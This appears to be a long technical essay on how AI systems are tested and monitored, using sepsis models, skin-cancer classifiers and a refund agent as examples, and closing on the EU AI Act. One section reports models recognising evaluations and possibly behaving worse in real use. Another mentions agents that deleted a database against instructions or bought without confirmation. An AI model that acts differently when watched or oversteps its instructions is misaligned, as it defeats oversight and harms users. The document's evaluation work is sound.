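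For the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log can meet this definition without giving the reason for any output. Suppose an entry shows that version 4.2 of the classifier received a certain photograph, estimated the probability of melanoma at 18%, and labelled it "harmless" because the threshold was 20%. An inspector can confirm the version, the photograph and the comparison with the threshold, but can't tell from the entry why the network estimated 18%. Recording the activity of every neuron would make the log much longer but still wouldn't give the inspector a readable reason.

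### Weighing a kilogram and scoring robustness

In metrology, a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the result's uncertainty. Calibration here means comparing an instrument with a standard of known value, and is unrelated to the calibration of a model's stated confidence. Possolo and colleagues stress that only results can be traceable, not instruments or laboratories. For example, a pharmacist who uses a calibrated balance carelessly doesn't get traceable weights.

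The chain for mass starts with the definition of the kilogram, which has been based on a fixed value of the Planck constant since 2019. Institutes turn the definition into actual masses in several ways, such as using a balance that compares weight with an electromagnetic force, or calculating the total mass of the atoms in a silicon sphere. Their results don't yet agree well enough for each institute to rely on its own. *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes how ten institutes compared their results between September 2024 and December 2025. The resulting consensus value has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

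Suppose a national institute's own weight adds an uncertainty of 0.03 mg, a calibration laboratory adds 0.4 mg, and the pharmacist's balance adds 3 mg (made-up figures). If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

√(0.02² + 0.03² + 0.4² + 3²) ≈ 3.03 mg

The pharmacist can report a mass with a 95% margin of about 6 mg, and anyone who doubts the figure can check each step. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the balance.

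Now take an agent with a robustness score of 0.85:

| | Mass of a 1 kg weight | Robustness of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester measures | Mass, which has one definition worldwide | The share of accuracy kept under changes that the tester chose |
| Reference | The consensus value of the kilogram | No agreed set of tasks and changes |
| Link to the reference | A chain of calibrations | None |
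| Stated uncertainty | Contributions from every link | Often only the effect of the sample of tasks |

The score is a ratio, so it needs no unit like the kilogram, but it does need agreement on what counts as a success and which changes to apply. Possolo and colleagues make a similar point about counting white blood cells. If a technician finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells, that count is meaningful only relative to a standard for what a neutrophil looks like, such as a varied collection of images. The technician should also report an uncertainty, here about 8 cells. Such a result can be traceable to a reference that the field accepts, although not to the international system of units.

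The accuracy of a skin-cancer classifier could become traceable in this way, but dermatologists would have to agree on a reference collection of lesions, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy and a stated uncertainty for each. Making robustness traceable would also require agreement on the changes made to the inputs. Testers could measure changes in brightness in physical units, but no comparable unit exists for how much a refund request has been reworded.

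Without an agreed reference, laboratories can't easily resolve their differences. Suppose two of them test the same agent and report robustness of 0.92 and 0.85, each with a 95% margin of 0.03 (made-up figures). Metrologists divide the difference by the combined margin:

|0.92 − 0.85| ÷ √(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 1.65

A value above 1 means that the stated margins don't explain the disagreement. One laboratory may have used paraphrases and the other typing errors. Both may have counted correctly, and neither can consult a reference to find out which score is "right".

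### What metrology institutes are building

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national metrology institute, says in its position paper *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that the world has had a physical measurement infrastructure for over 100 years but lacks what it needs for a digital one. In the laboratory's 2025 report on trustworthiness, Adel and colleagues note that accuracy and other basic characteristics have agreed metrics, but that ways of assessing newer ones, such as explainability, are not yet widely accepted.

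The usual proposal is to create reference datasets that work like standard weights. Heidenreich and colleagues call them "digital standards" and list benchmark datasets and metrics for robustness among the research tasks for 2023 to 2027. They also write that the field still lacks the methods needed for a metrological quality infrastructure. An international group is working on guidance. Its mandate, set out in BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI* and approved in February 2025, covers a common vocabulary, good practice in traceability and uncertainty for AI, and a metrological assessment of robustness.

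Work on dataset quality is further along. Germany's metrology institute has developed a framework called METRIC, which lists 15 aspects of a medical dataset to check before using it for a given task. BIPM (2025) describes these aspects as falling under the measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) adds a library of metrics for assessing the quality of medical data and a procedure for choosing among them. A tester could use these tools to compare two collections of skin images, but not to determine what robustness score a classifier should get.

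Other researchers want AI outputs to be usable as steps in longer calculations. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) argues that if a classifier's outputs come with a sound evaluation of their uncertainty, later calculations can take it into account. For instance, a program that adds up the area of lakes from a classifier's map of water could use the uncertainty in the map to calculate the uncertainty in the total.

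A reference dataset also has a weakness that a standard weight doesn't, because a network that has seen the dataset in training can memorise the answers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, from a 2021 meeting, describes one remedy. The organisers of FERET, an early evaluation of face recognition, gave researchers one part of the data and kept the rest for supervised tests. Custodians of a reference dataset would have to keep it secret in the same way, or replace it regularly and compare each replacement with its predecessor.

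### Following an output back to the training data

Finding a cause means asking what would have happened if something had been different. The direct way to test whether a training example caused an output is to train the model again without that example and see whether the output changes. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. If the developer removes one of n training examples, the loss on a case of interest changes by approximately

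(1 ÷ n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ e

Here e describes how the loss on the removed example responds to small changes in each weight, and g does the same for the case of interest. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. A positive result means removing the example would increase the loss on the case of interest, so the example was helping the model get this case right.

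With a single weight, the formula is g × e ÷ (n × H). If g is 3, e is 4, n is 1,000 and H is 2, the estimated change in loss is 0.006. If the curve is a hundred times flatter, with H at 0.02, the estimate rises to 0.6. When H is small, a small error in it causes a large error in the estimate. Deep networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, and their H is a matrix far too large to calculate exactly, so developers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve, which is often untrue of deep networks.

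*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi, 2021) compared the method's estimates with the effects of actual retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often poor for deeper ones. Their accuracy also depended on the network's width, on whether training had penalised large weights, and on the test image. A tester who gets a list of "most influential" photographs for a missed melanoma therefore can't assume that removing them would change the diagnosis.

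Juhan Bae and colleagues partially defended the formula in 2022. They argued that for deep networks it approximates how the model would respond if it stayed close to its present state, rather than what a fresh training run would produce. This approximation may help a developer find mislabelled images, but it is weaker evidence about what caused an error.

Researchers have since applied the method to larger models and made it more accurate. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which follows the effect of each example through the whole training run and predicts the results of retraining much more accurately. However, MAGIC needs roughly as much computation as a training run for each output studied.

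Text matching is faster. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a response from one of the institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds. If an agent based on such a model wrote "refunds are available within 14 days of purchase", the tool might find that phrase on thousands of shop websites. The model could have learned the phrase there, but the developers warn that a match is not evidence of a causal effect. The model might have produced the same sentence without those pages, or have learned the rule from pages that worded it differently.

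In 2026 the choice of method still depends largely on access. A developer with the weights, the training data and enough computing power can estimate influence and check a few estimates by retraining a small model. Anyone can use text matching if the developer has published the training data. A shop that rents a model without published data can do neither. At the 2021 workshop, Chuck Howell of the research organisation MITRE said that aviation engineers have to show that their testing tools are fit for use, and that tools for investigating why a model gave an output often fell short under such scrutiny.

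### Following a failure back to a component

An agent's failure could come from its prompts, tools, stored memories or search results, as well as from its language model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, because the search found a real document, the model reported it and the technician did as instructed.

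To make such a chain visible, they recommend that a log link each task to the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, changes to its memory, permission checks, human interventions and effects outside the system. They also report that it is still difficult to work out the type and location of a fault from these records. An investigator usually also has to run the task again with one component changed.

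### When test evidence expires

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability holds only for the configuration tested. Anyone who changes a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow should document the change and retest the affected parts.

It is hard to tell which parts of an agent's behavior a change will affect. With ordinary code, programmers can often work this out by reading the changed line. But if a shop adds a sentence about gift cards to its agent's prompt, nobody can tell by reading it whether the agent will now treat other refunds differently.

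When the new consensus value of the kilogram took effect in March 2026, laboratories could correct mass measurements based on the previous value by subtracting 5 micrograms per kilogram. An agent's score can't be corrected this way after a model update, so the shop has to test the agent again.

Regression tests rerun the old tests on the new version of a system. Adel and colleagues recommend them for relating an updated system to the one that testers examined before. If a shop checks an update with 30 conversations and finds no failures, then by the rule of three it can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Conversations it ran before the update don't lower that figure unless it has good evidence that the update changed little.

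A shop can look for unannounced changes by sending its agent the same few dozen requests every day and watching for a lasting shift in the results. If the agent has a memory, each conversation may also change how it handles the next. Pan and colleagues suggest that each time a system makes a lasting update to itself, it should be treated as a new version and have to qualify again.

The AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Adding a sentence to a prompt may fall well short of this legal threshold and still mean that last month's robustness score no longer applies to the system.

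### One failed refund

Suppose a customer orders a kettle on 26 February and receives it on 20 March. On 1 April the customer asks for a refund, which the shop allows within 30 days of delivery. The agent refuses. The details and figures in this example are invented, but the shop has kept the following log:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version from 25 March, prompt version 12 |
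| Order look-up | Ordered 26 February, delivered 20 March |
| Policy search | Current policy: refunds within 30 days of delivery |
| Written reasoning | "The order is 34 days old, so it is outside the refund period" |
| Action | Refusal sent, refund tool not used |

The shop can tell from this log that the database had the right dates, the search found the right policy, and no tool failed. It can also see that the provider updated the model a week before the refusal. If the shop last tested its agent in February, that test covered a different version.

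This is enough to put things right for the customer, who had received the kettle only 12 days earlier. It may also settle who has to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues mention, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares without needing to know what had gone wrong inside the chatbot.

To prevent another refusal like this one, the shop needs to know what caused it. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it counted from the wrong date, but that reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer. If the agent did count from the wrong date, it may have done so because the order date comes first in the look-up result, or because the new model learned from shops that count from the date of purchase. The refusal may also have been a chance result that would not occur again.

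The shop can test some of these ideas by restoring the recorded state and running the conversation again, 50 times for each variation:

| Variation | Wrong refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 |
| Different customer name | 17 |
| Delivery date listed first | 3 |
| Previous model version | 2 |

The refusal recurs in about a third of runs, so it was not a fluke. Changing the customer's name makes no noticeable difference. Either listing the delivery date first or going back to the old model prevents most of the failures. The failure therefore depends on the new model and the old layout together, and it makes little sense to single out one as the cause. The provider updated the model and the shop supplied the layout, so each could blame the other.

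The shop can't tell from these runs why the new model relies so heavily on the first date. Only the provider has the weights and training data to investigate that, and its estimates of what influenced the model might be wrong. But the shop can change the layout without knowing the cause, and then repeat its refund tests, because the new layout could affect the results. It can also search the log for other customers whom the agent denied a refund more than 30 days after the order but within 30 days of delivery, and refund them.

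## Judging whether a test result will hold in use

If the shop's agent passes its refund tests with the new layout, the shop still has to decide whether it will do as well with real customers. A clinic faces the same decision about a skin-cancer classifier that scored 91%. If cases fall into several types, then

accuracy in use = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …

where each s is the share of one type among the cases the system meets in use, and each a is the system's accuracy on that type. A test result carries over to use under three assumptions:

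- The cases are similar, so each type is as common in use as in the test.
- The conditions are similar, so the system's accuracy on each type is the same.
- The system is the one that the testers examined.

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of easy lesions and 70% of difficult ones right, and 80% of the test lesions were easy (made-up figures). Its test accuracy is 90%. At a specialist clinic where only 40% of lesions are easy, its accuracy would be 80%. A tester who knows the new mix can calculate this without another test. But if the clinic's camera also makes difficult lesions harder to read, the 70% figure no longer applies, and the clinic has to measure accuracy on difficult lesions again.

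### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging reaction to infection, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model is a fairly simple formula, not a neural network, so its problems did not come from weights that people can't interpret.

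Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent check in 2021. They used the records of about 38,500 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. These approximate counts follow from the published percentages:

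| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,100 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,850 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician intervened. Singh doesn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic measured how well the model predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise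 it, but clinicians need a warning before then.

Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that every hospital has to tune the model before using it. The company added, in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

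With a higher threshold, the model would raise fewer false alarms but catch fewer than a third of the sepsis cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The 183 patients are about 7% of those with sepsis, which matches the researchers' figure. There was one such patient for about every 38 stays the model flagged.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, which shows how much depends on timing:

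| Risk scores included | How often a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 87% |
| From before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| From before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, and these orders enter the records that the model uses. The researchers think the late scores partly reflect the doctors' suspicion. If so, the model relied on a shortcut that works well in a test on complete records but is of little use to a doctor who doesn't yet suspect sepsis.

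### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's range was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the study counted just the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

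The results still varied a lot between sites:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did worse at the two hospital systems made up only of large specialist hospitals, whose patients had more complex illnesses. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version similarly did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

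The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the sepsis model on its own patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations.

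### Equal scores, different behaviour

A result can also fail to carry over because the test didn't show what the model learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on the test but have learned different things.

Suppose every melanoma in a collection is both irregular (x₁ = 1) and dark (x₂ = 1), and every mole is neither. A classifier calculates

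w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

and answers "melanoma" if the result is above 0.5. Melanomas get 1 and moles get 0 for any w between 0 and 1, so the classifier has perfect accuracy whatever w is. Now a clinic uses a camera that makes every lesion look dark. Its moles get a score of 1 − w. With w = 0.8 that is 0.2, and the classifier is still right. With w = 0.3 it is 0.7, and the classifier calls every mole a melanoma. No number of further images like the original ones would have separated these two classifiers.

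Training favours neither rule here, and which one the model learns can depend on chance. In the case of the ruler beside the lesion, by contrast, training favoured the wrong rule because the ruler improved accuracy on the test images.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other chance details of training. The team then tested them on ordinary photographs and on altered ones:

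| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated photographs, the copies' scores varied about 20 times as much as on the unaltered ones. A copy's standard score barely predicted its score on altered photographs. This is partly a result of the study's design, because the standard scores were too close together to predict much. But a developer who has to choose among several equally accurate models faces the same problem. A larger network trained on far more images was more accurate on every altered set, but its copies' scores still varied much more on those sets than on the standard test.

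The evidence for skin images is weaker. The team trained ten copies of a skin-condition classifier and compared their accuracy for different skin types. For one type, accuracy varied more between copies than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). But the team checked four types, and chance alone would produce at least one such result about 11% of the time. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

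Equally accurate models can disagree about individual patients even on ordinary test data. D'Amour and colleagues add that these differences can grow when conditions change. They conclude that a stress test result applies to the trained copy that was tested, not to the design or the training method. A provider that retrains its classifier on the same data with a new seed therefore needs to repeat its robustness tests, even if the accuracy is the same.

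### New photographs for an old test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the steps that produced the original. They took photographs from the same website and period, and had workers check the labels under the same instructions. Every classifier did worse on the new set, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifier with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

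The researchers divide such a drop into three parts:

- Chance differences between samples could explain only about one point with 10,000 photographs.
- Developers may have tuned their models to the old test by using it over and over, which would make the old scores too high.
- The new photographs may be slightly harder, despite the care taken to match them.

If tuning to the old test were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after years of such tuning. In fact, they lost slightly less than the older ones. The relation between the scores was close to a straight line:

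new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model with 70% on the old test would get 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get 68.6%. Recht and colleagues could recover the original scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of the new photographs. Small differences in how people select images can therefore lower scores by ten points, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. An old test can help a buyer choose the better of two classifiers even when its scores are too high.

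In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found similar straight lines for many other changes in the data, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The relation was much weaker for some kinds of artificial noise, and for microscope slides of tumour tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. The tumour result is a reason for caution in medical uses, where differences between hospitals are common.

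These findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Recht and colleagues compared models whose original accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%, and a gap of ten points on the old test usually meant a gap on the new one. When models score within a few tenths of a point of each other, the old score is a poor predictor of which will perform better under new conditions. The relation can also fail when models got their scores by relying on a shortcut that is missing from the new data. Even if the ranking holds, as it did for the two versions of the sepsis model, a hospital still needs to know how many patients the better one misses.

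### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers also appear. A model that saw a question in training may remember the answer, in which case its score will be higher than it would be on new questions of the same kind.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Shanchao Liang and colleagues at Microsoft, tested whether models remembered material from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The team gave models the description of a fault, without any of the program's code, and asked which file needed fixing. The highest accuracy was 76%, compared with at most 53% on problems from projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that the models remembered something about the benchmark's projects, although a model could know where a popular project keeps its files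 without remembering the solution.

Leaked test questions don't always raise scores much. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Testers can reduce the risk of leaks by writing new questions, keeping them private, or using only material from after a model's training ended. A shop can test a model on last week's customer messages, as long as the provider has not trained on them.

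A model may also recognise a test and act differently. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Because the researchers asked directly, the result doesn't show how often a model suspects a test unprompted. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit, though a model might also suspect a test without mentioning it.

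An agent's ability to recognise tests distorts a result only if it changes how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent breaks the refund policy in 1% of conversations it takes for tests and 5% of those it takes for real. If it correctly recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, it will break the policy in 1.8% of test conversations and 4.2% of real ones. Running more test conversations would only measure the 1.8% more precisely. To estimate the real rate, the shop would have to make its tests harder to tell from real use, or check conversations with real customers.

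### A tie on a benchmark index and a gap at work

Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The research group Epoch AI merges their results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six models met that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored on average 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2.

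*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance at work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models for the benchmark. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools.

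A single index can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering. The two models both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in October.

The new ImageNet photographs tested the same skill on new cases, but Epoch's tasks required partly different skills, so there was less reason to expect the scores to match. Similarly, a shop can't conclude from Epoch's results that Claude Fable 5.2 would handle refunds better, because those results come from one organisation's research and design work.

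### Trials at the site of use

The most direct check is to run the system where people will use it, alongside existing practice. In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see its outputs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and New Hampshire before deciding whether to use it (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The model calculated scores every 15 minutes during 198,494 visits.

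Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis the team used. The mix of patients affected the score even more. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Much of the overall score therefore came from distinguishing fairly healthy visitors from seriously ill patients, which doctors can often do without help.

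Hiding the scores from doctors also prevents the alerts from influencing the diagnoses they are tested against. Doctors who see an alert may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and common definitions of sepsis depend on those orders, so the alert can help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues raise this concern about their own study, in which staff did see the alerts, although the rate of sepsis diagnoses did not change noticeably.

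A clinic that tries out a skin-cancer classifier has a related problem if doctors take biopsies only of suspicious lesions. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the classifier flags 200 of 1,000 lesions and biopsies find 40 melanomas among them. If doctors don't biopsy any of the other 800, the classifier appears to have missed nothing. If they carefully examine a random 100 of the 800 and find one melanoma, the best estimate is 8 missed cases and a sensitivity of 83%. But finding one case in 100 is compatible with a melanoma rate among the 800 of anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, so the true sensitivity could be below 50%. The clinic needs to examine a much larger sample or follow patients over time.

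A silent trial is harder to run with a customer-service agent. The shop can have the agent draft replies while staff answer the customers, and block its refunds or send them to a copy of the database. But the customer responds to what the employee wrote, so the trial tests each next step the agent proposes, not whether it can handle a whole conversation. After the trial, the shop could let the agent handle a small, random share of customers, with an employee approving each refund.

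A randomized comparison can also show whether the system helps, which accuracy alone doesn't. In 2022 Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported on a trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland that randomly determined whether staff saw sepsis alerts for each emergency department patient. Pharmacists also received the alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. A warning system with modest accuracy may therefore still be useful if the right people receive the alerts and act on them. The trial covered only one hospital, so others would need to check whether their staff respond the same way.

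### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can change after a successful trial, and researchers call the resulting change in inputs or performance "drift". Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* says a changed mix of patients may be the cause, but adds that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. A hospital can count alerts immediately, but it can't tell whether the model has become less accurate until it knows which patients had sepsis.

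Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring both the inputs and the outputs of a system. Testers can look for changes in the inputs, such as images from a new camera or more requests about a new product. They can also track how often the system declines to answer, how often staff overrule it, and how serious its errors are. Changes in the inputs are quick to detect but may be harmless, while errors matter more but take longer to confirm.

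Monitoring is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what result will lead to a retest. Otherwise, the people who rely on the system can explain away each bad week. The decision involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose the shop's agent mishandled 5% of conversations in its trial, and the shop now checks 200 random conversations a week. It expects 10 failures on average and decides to retest the agent if it finds 20 or more:

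| True failure rate | Chance of a retest in a given week |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the trial | 0.3% |
| 10% | 53% |

If the agent didn't change, the shop would have a false alarm about once in seven years. If the failure rate doubled, the shop would have a 90% chance of noticing within three weeks. A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. For serious failures, such as sending one customer's address to another, the shop should investigate after a single case. The shop also has to test again whenever it or the provider changes the system, whatever the weekly checks show.

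### Incident counts and failure rates

A count of failures is not a failure rate, because it also depends on how much people use the system. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars in California, where companies have to report disengagements, the occasions on which a test car leaves its autonomous mode. These are the figures for December 2017 to November 2019, with mileages calculated from the other two columns:

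| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times the rate. Even the rates don't rank the companies' safety fairly, because the companies may have driven on different roads and a disengagement is not a crash. The figures also leave out dangerous driving when nobody took over.

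Trends need similar care. Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month, which looks like slow progress. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that events occur independently, so that the variance of a monthly count equals its average. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice their average, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or the routes changed. Pan and colleagues therefore multiply the standard error by √2.03, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016. The monthly trend of −0.021 is then too uncertain to count as an improvement, and they recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise's fall of 7% a month remains clear after the same correction.

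Public reports about AI agents usually lack any such measure of use. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases are good evidence that such failures happen and can suggest what to test for. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because the reports don't include the number of tasks that went well.

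A shop can avoid this gap by recording every conversation and tool call, not just the complaints. In a made-up example, if wrong refunds rise from 12 to 30 a month while conversations rise from 10,000 to 50,000, the error rate has halved, from 1.2 to 0.6 per 1,000 conversations. If the agent has also started handling refunds above $500, the shop should count those separately, since a lower overall rate could hide more mistakes on large refunds.

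## Setting a pass mark and writing it into a standard

A shop that measures 0.6 wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations still has to decide whether that is few enough. It can compare the cost of those refunds with the cost of more staff. The maker of a skin-cancer classifier has less freedom to decide, because its errors harm patients who had no part in choosing it. EU law will also require the classifier to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness.

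### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Tamponi and colleagues call these provisions vague because they set goals without parameters, metrics or thresholds. Some of this detail is left for later, as the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

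Two other articles narrow the choice a little. Article 8 ties compliance to a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so each provider has to choose its own before testing. One maker of melanoma detectors could require a sensitivity of 80% and another 95%, and each could defend its choice in its risk assessment.

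The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble lists the late arrival of standards as one reason. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

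A classifier that is lawfully on sale before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. This could give makers a reason to delay improvements. The Commission can also limit specific requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection, so the rules for medical classifiers may change again. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mainly provided more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

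### The legal effect of a harmonised standard

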